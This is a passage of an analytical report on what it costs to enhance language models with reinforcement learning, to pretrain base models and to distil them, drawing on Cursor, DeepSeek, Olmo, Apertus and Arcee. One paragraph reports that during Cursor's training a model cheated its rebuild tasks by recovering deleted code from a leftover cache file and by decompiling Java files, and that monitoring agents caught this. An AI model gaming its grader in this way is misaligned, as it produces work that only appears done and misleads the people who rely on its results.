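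## Price the enhancement: is reinforcement learning making it expensive?

In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, every enhancement cost less than a tenth as much as pretraining the base model. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released a model it had trained using about three times as much compute as went into the base model. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of this change, though the cost of a run ranges from less than $30 to probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

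### Where the cost comes from

Ordinary fine-tuning uses existing examples, but in RL the model generates its own by attempting each task many times. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the hosting company Fireworks mentions 16 or 128 attempts per task. An attempt at a programming task might take 50 rounds of writing code and calling tools, and last ten minutes or longer.

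The cost of training depends heavily on the length of the attempts. Suppose an actor has 200 tasks and goes through the whole set ten times, making 16 attempts at each task every time, for a total of 32,000 attempts. If each attempt is 2,000 tokens long, training Qwen3 8B on them costs about $28 at the price Huynh gives. If each is an agent session of 200,000 tokens, training costs about $2,800, or about $22,500 with 128 attempts per task instead of 16. Generating the attempts costs extra, and a larger model costs more per token.

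RL also tends to waste hardware. In the simplest setup, the chips that update the weights sit idle while other chips generate attempts, and then those chips sit idle during the update. Dzhulgakov says this leaves half the capacity unused. Cursor and Fireworks keep both groups running, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. They also have to send the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, which may be on another continent. The full model is about a terabyte and changes every five to fifteen minutes. Because each update alters only some of the weights, they send just the changes, which can be 20 times smaller.

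Developers also pay for environments, which are practice copies of the software the model will use, each with tasks and a grader. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, though a developer can reuse them for later models.

Programming environments can be cheaper because public code often comes with tests. The dataset SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand and the change made all the failing tests pass without breaking any others. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Another method is to have a language model insert faults into working code. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer, says the company buys no environments, because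 GitHub has so much usable code.

Graders also need maintenance because models find ways to cheat them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it converted compiled Java files back into readable code. Cursor used monitoring agents to catch such tricks. A small team that missed these tricks would pay for training that mostly taught its model to cheat.

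### From $30 to hundreds of millions

The cheapest well-known reasoning model of early 2025 was trained without RL. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and cost a few tens of dollars according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It rose to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30, when the software stopped the model from ending its reasoning too early and added the word "Wait" instead.

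The few tens of dollars don't include the cost of preparing the data. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and used Gemini to answer them. They discarded the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, as graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and picked 1,000 varied examples, favouring those with long solutions. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000. Knowing how to select data therefore saved a lot of compute, but the project also depended on a strong base model and on Gemini as a teacher.

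TinyZero, from Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, used RL and cost under $30 in January 2025. It trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a number puzzle. A model with 3 billion weights learned to check and revise its attempts, while one with half a billion only guessed. This shows that anyone can afford to try RL on a small model with a narrow task and an automatic grader, but not that $30 can produce a generally better reasoner.

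DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the training that turned V3-Base into R1, according to the version of its paper that Nature published in September 2025. That covers 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, including the run for R1-Zero. The total is about 5% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, so another team would need more than $294,000 to repeat the work without DeepSeek's experience.

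In October 2025, researchers from Meta and several universities tried to make the returns on such spending predictable. Their project, ScaleRL, used over 400,000 chip-hours, including one run of about 100,000 on a model with 8 billion weights. At $2 to $5 per chip-hour, that run alone would cost $200,000 to $500,000. They found that the score S after RL compute C follows an S-shaped curve:

S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

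S₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45% after 10,000 chip-hours and 57% after 100,000. Increasing the compute to a million chip-hours adds only about 2 points.

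A team can therefore do a short run, fit the curve and estimate whether a longer run is worth the money. The ScaleRL researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted the second half well. Some changes to the recipe only made the model reach the ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A better base model also helped. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-weight model's result with about a sixth of the RL compute.

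The leading laboratories don't publish their RL budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. That changed quickly after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute was about equal to its pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so the RL may have cost about $250 million.

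Other developers spent a much smaller share. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending around 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that Google had spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro before increasing the share for Gemini 3. These figures cover training runs but not the experiments behind them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, far more than any single training run costs.

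### Composer: when the enhancement outgrew the base

Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents, and for years it relied mainly on other companies' models. For Composer 2, it compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their knowledge of programming and how well they tracked a program's state. Cursor chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, whose size Cassano calls almost "pre-training scale". The company then ran RL on programming tasks in simulated copies of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Each task appeared only once in training. To run these simulations, Cursor built a system that can handle hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at a time.

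Cursor tested whether continued pretraining was worth paying for when RL would follow anyway, using a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, then the same short fine-tuning and the same RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL, as measured by lower loss, earned higher rewards after it. Three copies of one model are weak evidence for a general law, but the result fits the earlier findings that a better base model gains more from RL.

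In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's Rush reports that average and best-of-k scores both rose during RL, and takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems. That is plausible, though in other studies base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to match RL-trained models.

Cursor compared the models on three benchmarks, mostly in its own scaffold. The scores are percentages.

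| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is doubtful, because Moonshot reports 73.0% for the unmodified Kimi K2.5 in a different scaffold. Cursor's training may mostly have taught the model to work well in Cursor's scaffold. But on Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scores almost 11 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5.

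Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users found traces of it. Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base in May 2026, and its own share of the compute rose to 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the base took one unit of compute, Cursor added about three units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5.

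Moonshot's figures give a rough price for those units. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, with 32 billion weights in use per token. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, so the base took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, that work would cost about $8 million. Cursor's share would then be about $25 million for Composer 2 and $47 million for Composer 2.5. The real bills could easily be twice or half as much, since RL uses chips less efficiently but Cursor had newer ones.

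Some of this compute went to continued pretraining rather than RL, and Cursor hasn't said how much. Either way, Composer 2 was not a cheap addition to an expensive base, because starting from Kimi saved Cursor only about a quarter of the final compute. Cassano says Cursor started from Kimi because learning to pretrain first would have delayed a useful model by a very long time. So the base model also saved Cursor time and let it build Composer 2 without know-how it did not yet have.

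Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. *Model Drop* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.5% and 69.4%, and GPT-5.5 at 77.8% and 82.7%. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 cost less than $1 per task, while its competitors cost up to $11. Some users were less impressed, and one wrote that the models were not even close in practice.

By then, Cursor was already moving away from borrowed base models. In May 2026, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In July, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had bought it, which gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips. Politics may have been another reason for the move. In November, Constantin (2026)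 reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

### A share of compute is not a share of capability

Kimi K2.5 alone achieved 59% of Composer 2's score on CursorBench, 77% on Terminal-Bench and 88% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so it contributed more than a quarter of Composer 2's ability.

One reason is that returns to compute diminish. If each doubling adds about the same number of points, the last 75% of the compute is only two doublings, from one unit to four. Kimi K2.5 is more than 22 doublings above a toy model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. The comparison is crude because pretraining and RL teach different things, but it shows how a small share of the compute can supply most of the ability.

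The benchmark percentages don't properly separate the base's contribution from RL's either. Without a capable base, Cursor's RL would have produced almost no successful attempts to learn from, so the base deserves some credit for the points that RL added. To measure the base's contribution, Cursor would have to apply the same training to a weaker base, as it did on a small scale in its Qwen test.

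### Ord's argument that RL is inefficient

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL was a bargain only while developers did very little of it. Part of the argument concerns how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, every token tells the model something, because the model predicts it and then sees the right answer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which Ord wrote, estimates this at about 3 bits per token for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

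H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's attempt of a million tokens gives at most a hundredth of that.

These are upper limits on the amount of information and don't measure how useful it is. Ord acknowledges that learning whether a program works can be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Developers can also get more information from each attempt. For Composer 2.5, Cursor found the point where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and inserted a hint there, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to behave without the hint as it did with it. This gives feedback on a single step instead of one score for a session of hundreds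 of thousands of tokens.

The other part of the argument is that extra RL raises scores less than extra thinking time does. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. Ten times as much RL improves the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

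Such increases added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny part of training. The table shows how much the total grows when a developer multiplies RL compute by ten.

| RL before, as a share of pretraining | RL after | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

Grok 4 had already reached the last row in 2025. Ord concluded that cheap growth in RL was almost over and that further gains would come mainly from longer thinking, which costs money each time the model is used.

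Small actors can use this comparison too. If someone spends $100 a year on a model's answers, letting it think three times as long costs another $200 a year, so a $2,800 RL run with the same effect would take 14 years to pay off. For a company that spends $10 million a year on answers, the same improvement is worth up to $20 million a year. This helps explain why a company like Cursor, which has many customers, trains its own model, and why most of those customers shouldn't train theirs.

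### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer thinking productive, but disputes that the cost of this thinking stays high. Like *The Price of Progress*, it estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

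Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. In the ScaleRL experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of its costs, so later recipes have probably improved.

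Epoch AI's criticism of the exact number is convincing, because two charts from one company cannot establish a general exchange rate between RL and thinking time. But the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on that rate. Once RL takes up half of training compute, multiplying RL compute by ten is expensive under any recipe, and better recipes only increase what the developer gets for the money. Leading models have improved greatly since Ord wrote in October 2025, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because developers have also changed their pretraining and recipes.

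### Reaching a fixed level or keeping up with the frontier

Ord and Epoch AI are partly answering different questions. An actor who wants a fixed level of ability, enough to sort letters or repair a certain kind of fault, benefits from every fall in cost, and RL is one cause of those falls. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods. With reasoning training, the developer reaches about the same level by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. RL raises post-training's share of the spending from 1% to 9% but cuts the total by almost 90%.

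An actor who wants to keep up with the frontier has to match what the leaders do next, and their spending on RL has risen. Cursor already knew how to post-train a model well, but its own compute still nearly doubled between Composer 2 and 2.5, and the successor was to use ten times as much in total. At the price assumed above, that would cost about $540 million.

The table compares these costs with two of the budgets used throughout. The last three rows are the rough estimates from above.

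| Enhancement | Cost | Share of $1 million | Share of $150 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions (s1) | About $30 | 0.003% | Negligible |
| RL on a small model with long agent sessions | $2,800 to $22,500 | 0.3% to 2% | Negligible |
| RL for R1 | $294,000 | 29% | 0.2% |
| Composer 2 | $25 million | 25 times the budget | 17% |
| Composer 2.5 | $47 million | 47 times the budget | 31% |
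| Ten times Composer 2.5's total, from scratch | $540 million | 540 times the budget | 3.6 times the budget |

For the hobbyist, prompting, free scaffolds and small fine-tuning runs are as cheap as ever. RL on a small model is too, as long as the answers are short and a program can check them. Cassano says that a model improves very quickly in the first phase of RL and that further gains then take a lot of compute in a second phase, so the hobbyist can pay for only the first.

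The team with $1 million can afford serious RL on one narrow task. It should first consider the cost of environments, since ten copied websites at $20,000 each would use a fifth of its budget. A task that already has a checker, such as code with tests, is far cheaper. The team also doesn't have to build its own training system. SemiAnalysis reported that start-ups offered RL as a service for about a fifth of the price on OpenAI's platform, but many were losing money, so these prices may not last.

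The mid-resourced company could pay for a run the size of Composer 2, but the same budget would also have to cover its experiments, environments and customer service. Cursor was probably larger than this company even before SpaceX bought it. Cassano says Cursor had tens of thousands of chips, and renting 10,000 at $2 an hour costs $175 million a year. The mid-resourced company may be able to afford to compete with the leaders in a single field for one or two generations of models.

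### Do released models pass the saving on?

When a developer releases a model after RL, everyone who downloads it gets the result without paying for the attempts, the idle chips or the environments. R1's users, for example, don't have to spend the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent. The same applies to later releases. In October 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training and particularly large gains in repeated coding, debugging and tool use. The company planned to release the weights on 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). An actor who had built on K3 could then get the improvement by switching models and perhaps repeating some cheap fine-tuning.

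The saving is greatest for common tasks, such as mathematics and general programming, because developers train for those. An actor with unusual software or private rules saves less. Kimi K2.5, for example, had already been through Moonshot's own training when Cursor tested it, but still scored only 36.0% on CursorBench. Developers also tend to keep their environments and graders private even when they release the weights, so someone who downloads a model usually gets the ability that RL produced but not the means to produce more of it. Prime Intellect is an exception, since it publishes environments for others to use.

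Companies that build on open models don't have to share their improvements. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on it, runs only inside Cursor's products, with no downloadable weights or public API. Other developers can start from the same base, but they would have to pay for the remaining 85% of the compute.

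## Price the alternative: can a mid-resourced actor pretrain its own base model?

A company that does not want to depend on Kimi or Qwen can pretrain its own base model. For a mid-sized model, the final training run now costs a few million dollars, well within a budget of $150 million a year, and organisations with much less money have managed it. But the final run is a small part of the total cost, and the resulting models have so far been weaker than the best free ones.

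### The cost of one training run

Of the six operations per weight and token in the estimate for Kimi K2.5, about two make a prediction and four work out how the weight should change. If a model uses N weights per token and trains on D tokens, then

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Take a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens.

1. Training takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
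2. An H100 chip can in theory perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, meaning a quarter of that speed, it performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour.
3. The run therefore takes about 3.2 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.5 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same method but assume 15 to 35% utilisation in pretraining and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. Within those ranges, the same run could cost from $3.5 million to $16 million.

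A real run also loses time to faults. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, published unusually full records for its 32-billion-weight model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second at full speed. At that rate, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 chip-hours. The main pretraining phase took about 980,000, a quarter more, because of crashes and other engineering problems. The whole process, from the start of training to a finished reasoning model, took 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, including nine days of post-training. The laboratory puts the total cost at $2.75 million.

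The best-known price of this kind is DeepSeek's December 2024 figure of $5.576 million for V3. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives $7.4 million at 25% utilisation. DeepSeek's figure implies about 33% utilisation, which is plausible for a skilled team that did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The figure is therefore credible as the price of one successful run, though people often quote it as the price of developing V3.

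### What the final run leaves out

Denain and Wu estimated the share of research computing that three companies spend on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column shows spending multiplied by the estimated share.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
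|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At MiniMax's share, the $6.5 million run above would imply a total of $29 million for its developer's research computing. The total would be $53 million at Z.ai's share and $68 million at OpenAI's. These totals are rough because one experiment can help with several models.

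The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though that is probably too low because the total still includes video research. Z.ai's spending figure includes outside computing services but not the servers it owns.

In theory, a company behind the frontier could skip much of the research by copying what worked for the leaders, and would then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's numbers fit this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

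Salaries and data add to these costs, and Arcee AI, an American start-up, has given a rare total that includes them. It had mostly adapted other developers' models, using 64 H100 chips, before it decided in July 2025 to pretrain a large one. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* quotes the company's figure of $20 million for four models in six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* attributes the full $20 million to Trinity Large alone and says it was about half of what Arcee had raised.

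The formula gives an estimate of only $3 million for Trinity Large's final run. But Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8 million at $5 per chip-hour. The chips ran at only about a tenth of their theoretical speed, perhaps because a model that uses so few of its weights per token keeps them waiting for data. Arcee also trained two smaller models as practice, each on up to 512 chips for a month or more.

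### A fault that the formula cannot price

Arcee's first attempts to train Trinity Large failed, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). Most layers of the model have 256 experts, and a router sends each token to four of them. After a promising start, the router sent more and more tokens to some experts and few to others, and the model almost stopped improving.

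The usual remedy gives each expert a bias b, which makes the router more or less likely to choose it. After each training step, the software changes the bias by

Δb = γ × sign(n̄ − n)

where n is the number of tokens the expert received, n̄ is the average and γ is a fixed amount. An expert 1% below the average gets the same push as one 90% below, so the biases keep overshooting. Arcee used this instead:

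Δb = λ × tanh(2(n̄ − n)/n̄)

An expert 1% below the average now gets 2% of the full adjustment λ, and one 90% below gets 95%. Arcee also averaged each adjustment with earlier ones to smooth out noise. Arcee was short of time, so it made five other changes at once, and nobody knows which of them solved the problem. At $5 per chip-hour, a cluster of that size costs about $250,000 a day, whether or not the model is improving.

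Arcee got much of its know-how from public work. The team spent about two months choosing a design from papers. It picked Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights, partly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2. Two other companies helped: DatologyAI prepared the data and Prime Intellect managed the chips. A small team could therefore learn to pretrain a large model in half a year, but it needed specialist partners and enough money to cover some failed runs.

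### What independent developers got for their money

The table applies the same assumptions to five attempts: H100 chips, 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Final pretraining run, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $0.13 million |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | $2.4 million |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | $3 million |
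| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $14 million |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 45 trillion | $25 million |

In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents. The machines exchanged updates only every hundred steps, because ordinary internet connections are too slow for constant exchange. The model performed roughly like Llama 2 models of similar size, which were by then more than a year old. This kind of decentralised training lets groups pool chips that they could not gather in one building, but it does not reduce the compute needed. The 32-billion-weight example above takes almost 50 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did.

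Apertus is a public project led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the national supercomputing centre. The project took about 6 million chip-hours, or $12 million at $2 per chip-hour, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. It aimed for legal compliance and wide language coverage rather than top scores. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they used only openly available text and removed sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

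Ettinger and colleagues tested the Apertus and Olmo base models alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024. The scores are percentages.

| Base model | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

Olmo 3 beat Apertus on all three with about a sixth of the compute. Llama 3.1 has as many weights as Apertus and trained on a similar number of tokens, but did far better. So the choice of data and the training recipe can matter more than a sixfold difference in compute. The comparison puts Apertus at a disadvantage, because the tests favour English and Olmo's developers ran them. But Olmo also won clearly on tests its developers had not used to guide their work.

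The next table uses GPQA scores to compare finished models with their competitors at the time of release. Guessing earns 25% on GPQA. The scores come from different testers, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Release | Score | Open model already available | Closed model already available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B Instruct | September 2025 | 27.9 | DeepSeek R1, 71.5 | OpenAI o1, 75 |
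| Olmo 3.1 Think | December 2025 | 57.5 | EXAONE 4.0, 74 | OpenAI o1, 75 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | Spring 2026 | 76.3 | Kimi K2.5, 87.9 | Claude Opus 4.6, 89.2 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 87.2 | Kimi K2.6, 91.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.1 |

The table understates the gap for Apertus and Olmo, because OpenAI had released much better models than o1 by then. It also understates the gap for Inkling, because the best models had almost reached the top of the scale. On Terminal-Bench, a harder test of command-line work, Thinking Machines reports 63.8% for Inkling, 82.7% for the open GLM-5.2 and 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

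Trinity's row also reflects a lot of post-training. Arcee spent most of its cluster time on pretraining, and its January 2026 preview scored only 24.4% on AIME 2025. After more post-training, Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 96.3%. Trinity's base model was about level with the base model of GLM-4.5, which Z.ai had released six months earlier and which Arcee had chosen as its target when it began. Because a newcomer has to target a model that already exists, the target will be old by the time the newcomer finishes.

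Inkling comes from a much richer company than the others. Axios reports that Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, before it had a product, and reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's cloud. If Inkling's final run were 12 to 23% of the company's research computing, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, that computing would cost $110 million to $200 million in total. Inkling was the best open-weight model from an American laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. It scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index against 38 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, though the best Chinese open models were still ahead.

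Experience from a first training run can make the second one cheaper, though. Inkling-Small, which Thinking Machines previewed on the same day, uses only 12 billion weights per token but matched or beat Inkling on several tests. The company credits better pretraining data and an improved training process.

### Pretraining alone does not mean independence

Several of these developers also relied on other companies' models. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's data mix, mostly by having language models rewrite web pages, for example as questions and answers. Arcee used examples from stronger teacher models for instruction training. Olmo 3's training included distillation, according to Epoch AI.

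Raschka writes in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* that Inkling's developers used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models only to start post-training, and then used most of the compute for RL, with more than 30 million attempts. So they needed other models' outputs to begin post-training, but did much of the later improvement themselves.

### Whether better methods can make up for ten times less compute

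Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a mid-resourced actor probably can't pretrain its own base model. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

Inventing better methods is unlikely to close such a gap, because testing them takes compute and the leaders can outbid others for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying is cheaper but slow. Even a laboratory that knew a rival's recipe on release day might need three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. The leaders can also copy the smaller laboratory, especially when it publishes its methods. Epoch AI thinks training on the leaders' outputs helps most, but narrows the gap severalfold rather than tenfold.

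The record of Chinese laboratories is the best evidence on the other side. SemiAnalysis tested open and closed models on tasks suited to each period of AI development and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the period. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current period of coding agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

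This is strong evidence that a laboratory with far less compute can soon reach a fixed level of capability. It is weaker evidence against Epoch AI's claim, which is about the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI released better models while the others caught up. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' combined score, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. According to RedMonk, Claude Opus 5 came first and Kimi K3 tenth on the Vals Index, a set of practical agent tests.

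Epoch AI's conclusion therefore seems right for a company trying to lead the field, but too pessimistic for one trying to follow a few months behind. For a company with $150 million a year, however, the gap is much more than tenfold. Anthropic spends that much about every day and a half, although part of that goes to serving customers.

### A competitive base or an adequate one

A base model is competitive if people would choose it over the best alternatives, and adequate if it does the job at hand after enhancement. Trinity Large was never the best open model, but in its first two months the preview version processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

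If a base model is adequate except for one weakness, continued pretraining is usually much cheaper than starting over. AI Singapore, a government programme, trained Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on another 200 billion tokens and then on millions of instructions to make it better at South-East Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, this took about 76,000 chip-hours, or $152,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining Apertus, a Swiss model with the same number of weights, took almost 80 times as many. For the extra $12 million, Switzerland got full knowledge of its model's training data, which it could not have got by downloading Llama. Benchmark scores don't measure that benefit, so each government would have to judge whether it is worth the money.

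**The hobbyist** cannot pretrain a useful general model. A gaming card that performs 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per second would take about 670 years to complete Olmo 3's main pretraining phase, even if the model fitted in its memory. Small practice runs are worthwhile for learning, but the hobbyist depends on other people's base models for real work.

**The team with $1 million** could pretrain a small model, but it would almost certainly be worse than a free one. If the team spent a fifth of the money on the final run, it could train a model with 3 billion weights on about 5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, which is free to download, on about 36 trillion tokens, using roughly ten times as much compute. Pretraining from scratch is worth considering only for unusual data, such as protein sequences or sensor readings, where a small specialised model may be enough. If free models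 lack a language or field, the team can afford continued pretraining on the scale of AI Singapore's.

**The company with $150 million a year** can pretrain an adequate base model. MiniMax and Z.ai did so with similar research computing budgets, and Arcee did so with far less. If the company spends 12 to 23% of its budget on final runs, it has $18 million to $34 million a year for them, enough for roughly one pretraining run the size of Inkling's, with little left for RL. It would also have to pay its researchers from another budget. Its model would probably trail the best open models by months and the closed frontier by more.

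For most such companies, pretraining is a poor use of money while strong weights are free. About $25 million would pay for either Inkling's final run, excluding the research behind it, or a Composer 2-sized enhancement of Kimi. Cursor enhanced Kimi first and moved to pretraining later. Pretraining makes more sense for a company that cannot accept the available licences, must account for all its training data, or wants to learn how to pretrain before it needs to.

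## Check whether a stronger model's outputs can stand in for its weights

An actor that can't pretrain or download a strong enough model may still be able to buy answers from one (the teacher) through an API and train a weaker model (the student) on them. This process is called distillation. The student is either a pretrained base model or built on one, so distillation can lower the quality of base model an actor needs but can't remove the need for one.

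### From prompts to a trained student

In outline, distillation through an API goes like this:

1. Gather prompts that resemble the intended task.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers, along with any reasoning the provider shows.
3. Discard bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests.
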